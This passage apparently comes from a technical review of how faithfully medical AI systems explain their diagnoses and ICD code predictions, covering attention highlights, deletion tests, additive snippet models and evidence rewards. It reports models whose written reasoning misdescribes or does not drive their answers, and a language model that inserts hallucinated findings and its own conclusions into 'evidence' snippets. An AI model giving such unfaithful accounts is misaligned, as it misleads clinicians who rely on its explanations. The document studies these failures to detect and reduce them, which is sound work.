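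Xu and colleagues call reasoning "decorative" if it does not drive the answer. They distinguish this from unfaithful reasoning, which misdescribes what drove the answer. Suppose a model recognises a pulmonary embolism as soon as it reads about the woman with the swollen calf, and only then writes that recent surgery and a swollen calf point to a clot. The written steps contributed nothing to the diagnosis. But they still explain it accurately if the model responded to those two facts, and accuracy matters more to a clinician than whether the steps drove the answer.

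A further experiment comes closer to testing this. The researchers changed a clinical detail in the question, such as the patient's age, the severity of a condition or whether a symptom was present. For the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, the reasoning mentioned the new detail in only 10.5% of cases. In 72.9%, it did not mention the detail and the answer stayed the same. For example, the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about acute mountain sickness and gave the same answer.

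In that example, the reasoning describes a different question from the one the model received. In many others, leaving the change out of the reasoning may be harmless. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the altered questions and found that the original answer remained defensible or at least ambiguous in 98.5% of them. A model that took the change into account and correctly treated it as irrelevant would keep its answer and might not mention the change.

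### Changing the finding that decides the diagnosis

The ambiguity largely disappears if the change calls for a different diagnosis. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built *MedEinst*, a benchmark of such changes, with 5,383 pairs of simulated patients covering 49 diseases. The two cases in a pair differ only in the findings that separate one disease from another. In one pair, a 22-year-old man has sudden, stabbing chest pain, a fast heartbeat, low oxygen and a family history of collapsed lungs. The intended diagnosis is pulmonary embolism in the version where he has had a blood clot in a deep vein, and a different disease in the version where he has instead had a collapsed lung himself.

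The main measure, the trap rate, covers only the pairs in which a model diagnosed the first case correctly. It is the share of these in which the model gave the same diagnosis again for the second case, where it was wrong. The published figures also reveal how often the model switched to the right diagnosis, and how often it switched to some third disease:

| Model | First case correct | Of these: switched to the right diagnosis | Of these: kept the old diagnosis (trap rate) | Of these: gave another diagnosis |
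|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 29% | 52% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 20% | 61% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 29% | 43% | 28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 29% | 43% | 27% |

Random variation cannot explain these failures. In the studies by Bolla and by Afolabi, noise made cited facts look more influential because it changed answers. In MedEinst, a failure is an answer that stays the same, so noise would lower the measured trap rate. Models in MedEinst often failed to follow a true and decisive finding about the patient, so the behavior of the models that followed false trial reports about mustard gas was not typical of all tasks.

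A more serious weakness is that the intended diagnosis may not be the only reasonable one. Chen and colleagues selected cases in which the two leading diagnoses were initially almost equally probable. A family history of collapsed lungs is still relevant in a young smoker with sudden chest pain, so a physician might well keep both diagnoses in mind for the second patient. Four physicians did review 1,500 of the pairs and judged 96.1% valid. Three language models had screened all the pairs earlier, but they were checking a diagnosis that the researchers had supplied, which is easier than finding it. Two of those models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, later failed on about half or more of the trap cases.

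The written reasoning was informative in some of these failures. In over 35% of GPT-5's errors, it omitted the decisive finding. The omission accurately indicated that the finding had not received due weight, and a clinician who knew which finding to look for could have noticed it was missing. In the remaining errors, the reasoning included the finding but gave it too little weight or explained it away. A program that checked only whether the explanation cited the decisive finding, such as the patient's blood clot, would have passed all of these. GPT-5 itself sorted the errors into these groups, and human experts checked a sample.

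## How faithful are the text highlights of classifiers that assign diagnosis codes?

A trained encoder does not produce written reasons for its predictions, but developers can highlight the words in the patient's text that seem to have led to them. Researchers have tested such highlights most systematically in diagnosis coding, where a classifier reads a discharge summary, which a hospital writes at the end of a stay, and assigns codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), such as I10 for high blood pressure.

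MIMIC-III, a standard collection of American intensive-care records, contains 8,922 codes. Its summaries average about 1,500 words and 16 codes each. The classifier gives every code its own probability and assigns those above a threshold, so each code needs its own highlight. Coding is easier than diagnosis in one respect, because the doctors have already worked out what is wrong. The summary often names the disease, so the word "hypertension" can be all the evidence a coder needs.

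### How a classifier produces highlights

Most highlights come from attention weights. According to *Beyond Label Attention* (2024), the most common coding classifiers compute a separate set of these weights for each code. Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, describe how this works in three well-known classifiers, CAML, LAAT and PLM-ICD. An encoder turns each token *j* of the summary into a vector *t*ⱼ. For a given code, the classifier gives every token an attention weight *a*ⱼ, with all the weights adding up to 1. It averages the vectors using these weights and compares the average with a vector *z* that represents the code. Written as log-odds, the result is

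Σⱼ aⱼ × (tⱼ · z)

where *t*ⱼ · *z* is a single number that measures how well the token's vector matches the code. A token's contribution is therefore the product of two factors, and an attention highlight displays only the first.

Suppose that, in a pneumonia case, the word "pneumonia" has an attention weight of 0.5 and a match of 1, so it contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The antibiotic "ceftriaxone" has a weight of 0.2 and a match of 6, so it contributes 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The highlight would rank "pneumonia" first, although "ceftriaxone" contributes more than twice as much to the code. The product of weight and match is itself only a rough guide to a word's influence, because the encoder has mixed information from the surrounding text into each vector.

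Gradient-based scores take account of more of the calculation. Edin, Maistro and colleagues (2024), in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, proposed one called AttInGrad:

scoreⱼ = aⱼ × ‖xⱼ ⊙ ∂f/∂xⱼ‖

Here *x*ⱼ is the token's vector when it enters the network, *f* is the output for the code, and ∂f/∂xⱼ is the gradient, the measure of sensitivity that MIRAGE also uses. The ⊙ multiplies the vector and the gradient number by number, and the bars give the length of the result. A length is never negative, so a word that counts against a code can score as highly as a word that counts for it. For example, the "no" in "no pneumonia" might be highlighted as evidence for pneumonia.

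A language model can also generate the highlights by picking out the passages in the summary that support a given code. If a separate classifier assigned the code, these highlights are after-the-fact explanations, like those GPT-4o-mini wrote for the blood count classifier.

### A physician's ratings and a simpler model

Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018) introduced CAML in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*. For each of 100 predicted codes, CAML and three other methods each supplied a 14-word excerpt, and a physician marked the excerpts that adequately explained the code. CAML's excerpts were informative for 46 codes, compared with 41 for a simple linear classifier and 36 for a network without attention.

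The highest number, 48, went to a method that used no classifier. It searched the summary for the four words most similar to the code's official description. (It had a small advantage, because the researchers left out the roughly 12% of cases in which it found nothing similar.) An excerpt can therefore satisfy a physician without any connection to the classifier's calculation. CAML's score shows that its attention often falls on sensible text, but nobody deleted that text to see whether CAML would still assign the code.

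In *Model Distillation for Faithful Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2022) tried to explain complex classifiers with simple ones. For each code, they trained a linear "student" model to reproduce the probabilities of an existing "teacher" model. The student adds up one fixed weight per word, so anyone can see which words it relies on. They defined the student's faithfulness as its agreement with the teacher on new summaries.

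The student of DR-CAML, a variant of CAML, ranked summaries much as its teacher did, with an average AUROC of 98. But the two models' code assignments agreed with an F1 of only 41.6, though a better threshold might raise this. For another teacher, an ordinary linear classifier trained on the correct codes matched the teacher's assignments more closely than the student did (51.1 against 45.4).

Two models can also agree on a code for different reasons. For one patient with depression, DR-CAML highlighted a passage mentioning an overdose, a suicide attempt and depression, while the student highlighted one about an evaluation by psychiatry. The student also gives each word the same weight everywhere, so "pneumonia" counts equally in "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", and the student cannot explain how the teacher handles negation, if it does. Wood-Doughty and colleagues sensibly suggest checking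 that the two models agree on a prediction before using the student to explain it, but this check would not detect when they agree for different reasons.

*Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes* (2022) used human evaluations to compare attention highlights with those from a student model. It concluded that a coding system still needs professional coders to work with it, even if it predicts codes more accurately than they do.

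### Deleting the highlighted words

Li and colleagues measured faithfulness and plausibility separately. To measure faithfulness, they deleted the tokens with the highest attention weights, or kept only those tokens, and ran the same trained classifier again. These are the comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests, except that they measure a fall in the accuracy of the codes instead of a fall in the classifier's probability. The table shows precision at 8, the percentage of the eight highest-ranked codes that are correct, on 19,931 summaries from the newer MIMIC-IV collection:

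| Classifier | Full summary | Top tenth of tokens deleted | Only the top tenth kept | Bottom tenth deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAML | 66.1 | 57.8 | 43.6 | 65.5 |
| LAAT | 69.0 | 21.7 | 58.4 | 68.7 |
| PLM-ICD | 69.8 | 37.0 | 62.9 | 68.7 |

The last column shows the results when the researchers kept the top 90% of tokens, deleting only the least-attended tenth, which serves as a partial control. Deleting these tokens lowered each classifier's score by about one point or less, while deleting the most-attended tenth lowered it by between 8 and 47 points, so shortening the text does not alone explain the losses. Deleting random words would be a stricter control, because the least-attended tokens may be mostly punctuation and filler.

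LAAT performed far better when given only the highlighted tenth of the summary than when given the other nine tenths. This is strong evidence that its attention finds the words it depends on. Removing words also breaks up sentences, which might confuse a classifier, but LAAT still performed fairly well on the highlighted words alone, which are even more broken up. CAML's highlights look much less faithful, because CAML performed better without them than with only them.

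PLM-ICD's performance fell less than LAAT's when its highlighted words were missing. Li and colleagues suggest that PLM-ICD's earlier training on medical text helps it find the same information elsewhere in the summary, so the smaller drop doesn't mean its highlights are less faithful. PLM-ICD also performed best with the highlighted words alone, so the two tests rank the classifiers differently.

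Like EviCare's ablation results, these figures are averages, so they can't show whether the words marked for diabetes produced a particular patient's diabetes code.

### The most plausible highlights came from another model

To measure plausibility, Li and colleagues had annotators with a medical background mark the evidence for each code in 150 summaries. They compared these marks with highlights from the three classifiers and from several language models. Google's Gemini 2 Flash did best, with an F1 of 30.1 for marking the same words in the same places. LAAT scored 5.0, PLM-ICD 4.3 and CAML 3.1.

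Gemini was given each correct code with its description and only had to find matching text. Its highlights were the most plausible in the study, but they don't explain the classifiers' predictions because Gemini took no part in making them. Adding five annotated examples to Gemini's instructions improved its highlights further. For high blood pressure, its F1 rose from 27.0 to 53.8. This made the evidence for the classifiers' predictions more convincing, even though the classifiers and the causes of their predictions hadn't changed.

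The gap between Gemini and the classifiers is partly due to the length of the highlights. The comparison used 200 highlighted tokens per code from each classifier, while the annotators had marked about 13 tokens. Based on the published counts, PLM-ICD could have achieved a score of at most about 13, even if its highlights had included every word the annotators chose. With 50 tokens per code and only the 50 most common codes, it scored 9.5.

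People also disagree about which words are evidence for a code. A second annotator marked the evidence for some of the codes in 13 of the summaries, and the two annotators' choices matched with an F1 of only 53. A classifier that reproduced one annotator's choices perfectly on these codes would therefore score 53 against the other's.

Words that look random to a reader can carry the information that a classifier uses, especially since each token's vector also reflects the words around it. In one patient with an abscess of the scrotum, PLM-ICD's highlights looked randomly scattered, while Gemini marked phrases that name the abscess. A coder would reasonably prefer Gemini's highlights, but across the whole test set, PLM-ICD could rank codes well from its most-attended tokens alone.

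Li and colleagues then trained PLM-ICD to attend to the words that Gemini had chosen. Its match with the annotators rose from 9.5 to 10.6, and its coding accuracy fell slightly, from an F1 of 73.4 to 73.3. This training directly improves plausibility, but it might move the attention weights away from words that still influence the code through the second factor, *t*ⱼ · *z*. Repeating the deletion test on the retrained classifier would show whether its highlights had also become more faithful.

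### Evidence that a professional coder would accept

Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025) obtained much better matches in *The Anatomy of Evidence*. They used MDACE, which contains records from 302 hospital admissions in which professional coders had marked the evidence for each code. They applied AttInGrad to two versions of PLM-ICD, one trained with marked evidence and one without. In about 80% of 586 test cases, the better version highlighted at least one word that the coders had marked.

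Requiring one shared word is a much lower standard than the F1 that Li and colleagues used, so the two results don't conflict. The lower standard may still be right for a coder who only needs to find the relevant part of a long document. Beckh and colleagues also judged that about half of the highlights that shared no word with the marked evidence had the same meaning as it. Many records mention the same disease in several places, and the classifier may have highlighted a different mention.

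The test included codes that the classifier had not assigned, which made up about 36% of the cases for the version trained with marked evidence. A highlight for one of these codes can match the coder's evidence perfectly, but it can't explain an assignment that the classifier didn't make. Exact matches also had a lower average probability than partial matches (0.61 compared with 0.69). Beckh and colleagues recommend that developers who plan to use a system in practice focus on the codes it predicts, and at least report how many of those are wrong.

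Plausible and faithful explanations can require different highlights, as drug names show. The classifiers sometimes marked "acyclovir", an antiviral drug, as evidence for shingles. Beckh and colleagues consider this correlation questionable, because doctors can prescribe a drug for several diseases, and a drug given after the diagnosis can't justify it. But if the classifier did respond to the drug's name, a faithful highlight must include it. Removing the word would make the explanation look more plausible but hide the classifier's reliance on it. The standard for plausibility also varies between studies. The annotators in the study by Li and colleagues accepted the heart drug digoxin as evidence of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat.

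Repetition creates a similar conflict. Beckh and colleagues found that classifiers often highlighted the same finding several times, and they suggest removing the duplicates if users don't want them. A coder needs only one mention of hypertension, but the number of mentions matters for a faithful account. Suppose a summary mentions hypertension four times, each mention has a match of 4 with the code, and the rest of the text gets almost no attention. Under the attention formula, each mention has a weight of 0.25, and the log-odds are 4 × 0.25 × 4 = 4. If a researcher deletes one mention, the other three have a weight of one third each, and the log-odds are still 4. A coder who saw a single highlight would wrongly assume that the code depended on that mention.

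Beckh and colleagues also advise highlighting whole words, which makes highlights easier to read without changing their meaning much. Networks split long words into pieces, so a highlight may otherwise cover only "pirin" in "aspirin". Capital letters caused a more serious problem, as both classifiers missed "HYPERBILIRUBINEMIA" (high bilirubin in the blood), which the network had split into nine pieces.

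### Did cancer classifiers need the experts' evidence?

One might expect a good classifier to depend on the passages that experts mark as evidence for a diagnosis. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability*, using 128,649 pathology reports and 69 possible sites of the original cancer. Specialists had marked the passages that justified the site, usually one per report. The passages averaged about 14 words, or 4% of the report.

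The researchers trained two classifiers in three ways. One version learned from complete reports, another from reports without the marked passages, and a third from the passages alone. All the versions then classified complete reports:

| Training text | Accuracy, standard classifier | Accuracy, classifier with phrase-level attention |
|---|---|---|
| Complete reports | 88.5% | 90.0% |
| Reports without the marked passages | 88.1% | 90.0% |
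| Marked passages only | 80.1% | 78.0% |

Leaving out the experts' evidence during training made almost no difference to accuracy. It mattered a little more for rare cancers, as an F1 score that counts every cancer site equally fell by 1.4 points for the standard classifier and 1.8 for the other. Metzner and colleagues infer that passages experts find crucial may be less important to a classifier, which can use many other parts of a report.

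This experiment shows that a classifier can learn the task without the marked passages, but not that the classifier trained on complete reports ignored them. As with BEEP, it compares separately trained models. The marked passages were also missing only from the training reports, not from the test reports. The low accuracy in the last row is also ambiguous, because that classifier was trained on 14-word passages but tested on reports of about 550 words.

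Metzner and colleagues also calculated sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but again with probabilities from the separately trained versions. The passages scored low on comprehensiveness. Sufficiency was better and comprehensiveness worse for common cancers than for rare ones. They think this reflects the classifiers' greater confidence about common cancers, not a difference in the quality of the evidence. A direct test of faithfulness would delete each marked passage from the input of a single trained classifier, along with any other text that reveals the cancer site.

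Attention gives another reason not to treat a match with experts as proof that a classifier used their evidence. Metzner and colleagues measured how much of the experts' evidence was among the words with the highest attention weights. The classifier trained without the marked passages matched the experts about as well as the one trained on complete reports. It had evidently learned from other text what sort of words indicate a cancer site, and its accuracy had not depended on learning from the experts' evidence.

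Adding the marked passages to the complete reports as extra training examples increased the match with experts and slightly improved accuracy, from 90.0% to 90.4% for the classifier with phrase-level attention. Adding the same number of complete reports instead raised accuracy to 90.8% and, by one of the two attention measures, improved the match about as much. The marked passages therefore helped accuracy less than additional reports did, and their advantage for plausibility was small.

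### Deleting keywords one after another

Another way to test highlights is to delete the highest-scoring words one by one and plot how the predicted probability falls. Miok, Škrlj and colleagues (2025) did this in *TT-XAI* for a classifier that predicts which patients with kidney stones will have a long hospital stay, which is an outcome rather than a diagnosis or a code. They compared ordinary LIME, which can select any word, with a version restricted to keywords and medical terms. A faster fall gives a smaller area under the curve, which should mean the explanation is more faithful. The area was 0.668 for the restricted version and 0.742 for ordinary LIME.

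This is weak evidence that the restricted version is more faithful. The test covered only 20 patients, all with correct predictions, and it compared the two versions of LIME with each other, not with random deletion. The area under the curve also depends on where the curve starts. A curve that stays at 0.70 has an area of 0.70, although deleting the words had no effect. One that falls steadily from 0.90 to 0.60 has an area of 0.75, which looks worse. Reporting the fall from each patient's starting probability would avoid this problem.

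Miok and colleagues also asked three specialists to rate explanations of the long stays that a separate language model had written from the discharge summaries. The average rating was 3.15 out of 5 when the model's prompt included the keywords and 2.58 when it didn't. These ratings apply to the language model's writing, not to the classifier's use of the keywords.

### What carries over to retrieved snippets

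Researchers can apply the same deletion tests to retrieved snippets, and they need controls here too, but they should measure the effect on each diagnosis separately. A highlight belongs to one code, whereas a retrieval trace often lists the same snippets for every diagnosis the system predicts. If the system predicts heart failure, anaemia and kidney disease, a snippet might be essential for one and irrelevant to the other two.

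However, removing a guideline snippet will often have a much smaller effect than the 47 points that LAAT lost, even if the model used the snippet. A highlight is part of the text being classified. If a researcher deletes every mention of a patient's positive blood culture from a summary, the classifier can't recover that fact from its training. A guideline snippet is added to the patient's note, so removing it leaves all the facts about the patient in place, and the model may have already learned the rule in training. Comparing the two numbers would therefore make highlights look like better explanations merely because nothing else could replace them. An excerpt from the patient's own record is more like a highlight, since training can't replace what it contains.

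Snippets are easier to test than highlights in another respect, because a researcher can remove a whole snippet without altering the patient's note, and it is normal for a note to have no guideline beside it. Removing a tenth of the words from a discharge summary leaves a text unlike anything a hospital would produce, so some of the effect on the classifier's output may come from the broken text.

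## Can a classifier be built so that its retrieved evidence must drive the prediction?

Removal tests examine a finished classifier, but developers can also design one whose prediction has to depend on the retrieved evidence, by giving the predicting component no other input. RED, the depression detector, gives its language model only interview excerpts, but the model reads them all together, so nobody can tell how much each one mattered. *Towards Reducing Diagnostic Errors with Interpretable Risk Prediction* (McInerney, Dickinson and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that scores each snippet separately and combines the scores into a risk with simple arithmetic.

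### One score per snippet

The system estimates the risk that doctors will diagnose an intensive-care patient with cancer, pneumonia or pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs). It is meant for the period when the doctors are still uncertain, and it works only with record evidence:

1. A language model, FLAN-T5-XXL, goes through the patient's earlier notes with a list of queries. These are the three diagnoses and some risk factors that a clinician suggested, such as a fever or trouble swallowing.
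2. For each note and query, the language model first answers yes or no to a question such as whether the patient is at risk of pneumonia. If the answer is yes, it writes a short snippet of evidence, often in its own words.
3. ClinicalBERT, an encoder trained on clinical notes, turns each snippet into a vector without access to the other snippets or the full notes.
4. The system averages the vectors and calculates the risk of each diagnosis.

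For diagnosis *i* and snippets *e*₁ to *e*_E, the formula is

p(diagnosis i) = σ( bᵢ + wᵢ · (1/E) Σⱼ f(eⱼ) )

Here *f*(*e*ⱼ) is the vector of snippet *j*, *w*ᵢ is a vector representing the diagnosis, and σ converts log-odds into a probability. The starting value *b*ᵢ is the log-odds of the diagnosis among the training patients. The product *w*ᵢ · *f*(*e*ⱼ) is the snippet's score, so the predicted log-odds are the starting value plus the average score.

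Models of this type are called neural additive models. A neural network scores each input separately, and the prediction is normally the sum of the scores. Most of these models take single numbers as inputs, such as age or blood pressure. McInerney and colleagues used text snippets, and they averaged the scores instead of summing them because the number of snippets varies between patients and averaging worked better.

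The system also shows a "vote" for each snippet, σ(*b*ᵢ + *w*ᵢ · *f*(*e*ⱼ)), which is the risk it would output if that snippet were the only one. Each vote depends only on its snippet, whereas each of BEEP's votes depends on both an abstract and the patient's whole note.

A clinician has no time to read every snippet, so the system sorts them by

(1/Q) Σᵢ (wᵢ · f(eⱼ))²

where *Q* is the number of diagnoses. Squaring favours snippets that matter a great deal for one diagnosis. A snippet with scores of 2.4, 0 and 0 gets a value of 1.92, and one with scores of 1, 1 and 1 gets a value of 1. Without the squares, the second would rank higher (1 against 0.8). Squaring also removes the sign, so strong evidence against a diagnosis can appear at the top of the list.

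### Why an exact score can still mislead

In an invented example, 10% of patients have pneumonia. For one patient, the system has three snippets, with scores of +2.4, +0.6 and −0.6. Adding their average, 0.8, to the starting log-odds of −2.20 gives −1.40, or a risk of 0.198.

| Snippet | Score | Its own vote | Risk without this snippet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.4 | 0.55 | 0.100 |
| 2 | +0.6 | 0.17 | 0.215 |
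| 3 | −0.6 | 0.06 | 0.332 |

A clinician who sees 0.55 beside the first snippet could easily conclude that the system rates pneumonia as more likely than not, although its estimate is below 0.2.

Removing the second snippet raises the risk from 0.198 to 0.215, even though the snippet appears to support pneumonia, with a positive score and a vote above the 10% starting risk. The risk rises because the snippet's score was pulling the average down. In general, removing a snippet with score *s* from *E* snippets with an average score of *m* changes the log-odds by (m − s) / (E − 1). Removal therefore raises the risk if the score is below the average and lowers it if the score is above, regardless of the score's sign.

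Averaging also makes the risk depend on how much else is in the record. If the language model added seven snippets with a score of zero, the patient's risk would fall to 0.124 without any new evidence against pneumonia. McInerney and colleagues noticed that the votes of individual snippets looked too extreme, and suggest that strong snippets may be compensating for the many that contribute little.

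Summing the scores instead of averaging them would solve this problem, since removing a snippet with a positive score would then always lower the risk. But clinical records contain repeated text, and a sum counts every copy in full. Summing the scores of the three snippets would give a risk of 0.55, and adding a second copy of the first snippet would raise it to 0.93. With an average, the copy raises the risk from 0.198 to 0.27.

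The scores are exact in either case, which gives the design an advantage over a prompted language model. Once the system has the scores, a researcher can calculate the effect of removing any snippet or combination of snippets without running the network again. A display could therefore show what the predicted risk would be without each snippet, instead of showing the vote.

The drawback of this simple design is that one snippet cannot change the effect of another. In the earlier heart failure example, the guideline was of little use without the echocardiogram result, and an additive model cannot represent that dependence. If the system scored a guideline passage alone, the passage would get the same score for every patient. The design therefore suits evidence from the patient's record much better than external knowledge.

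### Useful snippets, and a few changes of mind

Four clinicians tested the system on records from MIMIC-III. They first reviewed a patient's record, for almost three minutes on average, and estimated how likely each diagnosis was. They then read and rated the top snippets one at a time. The researchers compared the full system with a variant that sorted the same snippets by the language model's confidence in its wording, and another that used original sentences from the record instead of generated snippets.

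| Version | Rated useful or very useful (average over clinicians) | All ratings combined |
|---|---|---|
| Generated snippets, sorted by score | 37.8% | 20 of 53 |
| Generated snippets, sorted by confidence | 24.2% | 10 of 55 |
| Original sentences, sorted by score | 25.6% | 13 of 56 |

Sorting by score seems to help. The advantage over original sentences is less certain, because the difference between 20 of 53 and 13 of 56 could be due to chance. The ratings measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. Only the formula supports the claim of faithfulness, and its exactness doesn't depend on whether clinicians found the snippets useful.

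The clinicians changed their estimates in seven cases. In two, they raised the likelihood of a diagnosis that a later note confirmed, but both came from the variant sorted by confidence. Two of the other five came from the full system. In one of them, a snippet mentioned a history of CLL (chronic lymphocytic leukemia), and the clinician changed the likelihood of cancer from "unlikely" to "very likely".

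That change counts against the system because the researchers' labels did not include cancer for this patient. The labels came from a second set of prompts, which extracted confident diagnoses from later notes. Clinicians judged roughly 80% or more of the extracted diagnoses correct for each disease, but they did not check how many the prompts had missed. CLL is a cancer, so the change was probably reasonable.

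### How much accuracy does the design cost?

McInerney and colleagues conclude that the additive design does not reduce performance. They compared it with ordinary "black-box" encoders, whose predictions do not split into separate scores:

| Input | Classifier | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated snippets | Additive | 73.3 | 23.4 |
| Generated snippets | Black box (BERT) | 74.0 | 31.5 |
| Full record | Additive, one score per sentence | 79.5 | 30.1 |
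| Full record | Black box (Longformer) | 79.6 | 37.9 |

The additive models rank patients by risk almost as well as the black boxes, as measured by AUROC, but their F1 scores are about eight points lower. On the generated snippets, the additive model found only 15.0% of the true diagnoses, compared with 22.7% for BERT. This may be because averaging pulls the risk back towards the starting value, so fewer patients cross the threshold. If so, a lower threshold would recover some of the loss.

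Replacing the record with generated snippets lowered AUROC more, by about six points. The snippets omit information that the classifiers could have used, and readers cannot tell from any score what the language model left out.

### Judgments hidden in the snippets

The formula shows exactly how each snippet affects the prediction, but not whether the note supports the snippet. A clinician compared generated snippets with their source notes and found five that were wholly or partly hallucinated. One listed a history of heart failure, although the note mentioned only a coronary bypass operation.

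The raters had judged three of the five useful. All three came from the full system and make up about 15% of its 20 useful snippets. The raters also believed they had seen four of the five findings in their own review of the record. McInerney and colleagues think some of these findings may have been true of the patient at another time.

A removal test would not expose such a snippet. If the invented heart failure raised the predicted risk of pulmonary edema, deleting the snippet would lower that risk again, as its score predicts. The explanation would be faithful to the classifier even though it was wrong about the patient.

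A snippet can also contain a prediction. One described an abnormal heart rhythm, atrial fibrillation, and ended with the sentence "The patient is at risk of pulmonary edema." This closely follows the wording of the prompt, which asked why the patient was at risk of the condition in the query, so it was probably the language model's own conclusion and not part of the heart tracing report. ClinicalBERT could then give the snippet a high score by responding to this sentence alone. The clinician would see a score attached to "evidence", but the judgment would have been made inside a language model that nobody can inspect. This snippet led a clinician to move pulmonary edema from "unlikely" to "somewhat likely", one of the two successful changes of mind.

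Even a snippet without such a sentence reflects the language model's judgment, because the system produces a snippet only if the model first answered yes. The system also adds the query and date to each snippet before scoring it. ClinicalBERT therefore receives "the patient has a cough" labeled with a query about pneumonia, and that label may account for part of the score.

Developers could measure this influence by deleting the label and any concluding sentence, then scoring the snippet again. They could also use only original sentences, which rules out invented findings and gave a better AUROC in this study. A doctor's sentence can also contain a judgment, but the clinician can find it in the record and see who wrote it.

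### Later additive models

The closest successor, CALM, does not use retrieval, and it predicts death rather than a diagnosis. *Additive Large Language Models for Semi-Structured Text* (K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson, 2025) describes how CALM splits a clinical note into its usual sections, such as the medical history and the physical examination. A language model scores each section separately, and the prediction is again a starting value plus an average of the scores.

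CALM divides every note into the same sections, so its average is a sum divided by a constant, and a long record doesn't dilute a strong finding as it does in the earlier system. But a clinician can't tell from a score for "medical history" which sentence in that section mattered.

CALM was slightly less accurate than ordinary fine-tuned language models at predicting death in hospital. With the largest model, its area under the precision–recall curve (a measure suited to rare outcomes, where 1 is perfect) was 0.496, compared with 0.532 for the ordinary version. For death within 30 days of discharge, CALM matched or slightly outperformed the ordinary version with all four models tested.

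K and colleagues also built a version that can represent relationships between sections, for instance when a normal-looking laboratory value becomes worrying at a certain age. It adds a score for every pair:

z = ((1 − β) / M) Σᵢ ℓᵢ + (β / number of pairs) Σᵢⱼ ℓᵢⱼ + b

Here *M* is the number of sections, ℓᵢ is the score of one section, ℓᵢⱼ is the score of a pair, and β determines how much the pairs count. At its best setting, this version improved on plain CALM for four of five language models. But the explanation grows quickly with the number of inputs. Eight sections have 28 pairs, and the 50 questions and answers that the researchers used as an alternative input have 1,225. Those answers also came from a language model, so they can contain the same hidden judgments as McInerney's snippets.

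### Predicting from a fixed list of findings

Another way to limit hidden judgments is to replace free text with named values. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) describes a system for children with suspected appendicitis. A language model extracts specified features from the clinician's description, a program discards impossible values, and a separate model made of many decision trees (XGBoost) calculates the risk. The language model then writes a report on the result. The risk can depend only on the extracted values, which a clinician can check against the description.

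A fixed list of concepts works well when doctors already know which few findings matter, but it can be far too narrow for diagnosis coding. In *ShifaMind*, Sved and Lu (2026) tested a strict "concept bottleneck", a classifier that reduces a discharge summary to 160 numbers, one for each medical concept such as fever or anticoagulation, and assigns codes from these numbers alone. Its F1, averaged equally over the 50 codes in the test, was 0.164, compared with 0.712 for their own classifier, ShifaMind.

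ShifaMind recovers the accuracy by giving up the guarantee. It also shows clinicians a score for each concept, but these scores come from a separate part of the network, which could be deleted from the trained classifier without changing any diagnosis code. The network predicts the codes from a vector of 768 numbers, which it builds with 160 "queries" that each start out as one concept. Sved and Lu emphasise that the text can affect the codes only through this vector. But none of their training objectives forces a query to keep representing its concept, so the query that began as "fever" may end up collecting other information.

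A strict bottleneck has a related weakness called leakage, in which the value for a concept carries more information than the concept's name implies. For example, a classifier could learn to encode "probably pneumonia" in slight variations of its value for "fever". *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), a study of a severe form of lung failure, uses a language model to extract additional concepts from clinical notes and argues that these are less likely to leak the diagnosis. This is reasonable for leakage that arises in training, but a language model with no such training can still write its own prediction into the evidence, as the snippet about pulmonary edema shows.

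### Rewarding a model for using its evidence

All these designs restrict the classifier's input. Developers can instead train a language model to rely on the evidence while leaving it free to use the knowledge stored in its parameters. They use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward.

Chen and colleagues, whose medical search model made more unsupported claims after training on correct answers alone, changed the reward to prevent this. The main part of the new reward is

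reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) × (1 if every claim passes, otherwise 0)

A claim passes if it cites a retrieved text and a separate program gives a probability above 0.7 that the text implies the claim. If any claim fails, the credit for a correct answer is multiplied by zero. Smaller terms reward stronger support and relevant searches, and penalise unnecessary searches. The share of claims that were uncited or unsupported fell from 31.8% to 4.7%, with no loss of accuracy. When the researchers kept a bonus for supported claims but dropped the multiplication, the share was 12.8%.

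This reward still concerns citation correctness, so a model could earn full credit for a post-rationalisation. Chen and colleagues say themselves that their method enforces support and cannot ensure that the evidence influenced the decision. Still, their test with irrelevant evidence, and a further one with no evidence, suggest that the training did increase influence on average:

| Model rewarded for | Retrieved evidence | Irrelevant evidence | No evidence |
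|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 74.6% | 69.4% | 67.8% |
| Correct answers with supported claims | 75.1% | 58.5% | 54.6% |

The exact size of the drops is doubtful because the figures in the first column are identical to the averages over the complete benchmarks, while the other two columns come from a sample of 800 questions. Both models have this problem, so the contrast between them remains.

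The table also shows that dependence on evidence lowers accuracy when the search returns nothing useful. In that case, the model trained to support its claims did 11 to 13 points worse than the other one. It had instructions to say when the evidence was insufficient, so some of the lost answers may have been sensible refusals. A hospital might prefer a refusal to an answer from memory, but it would need to know how often each occurs. The model still answered more than half of the questions correctly without any evidence, so many of its citations may support answers it would have given anyway.

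Two other projects train models with rewards for the steps between question and answer. *Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses general-knowledge questions and defines three kinds of faithfulness for a model that searches as it reasons. Each search should follow from the reasoning before it, the reasoning after a search should use what the search found, and the final answer should follow from the last reasoning step. Search-R1, a model trained only for correct answers, met the second condition in 56% of cases on questions that require several facts. Training with rewards for these conditions improved the second by about 14% and the third by about 8%, and made the answers slightly more accurate.

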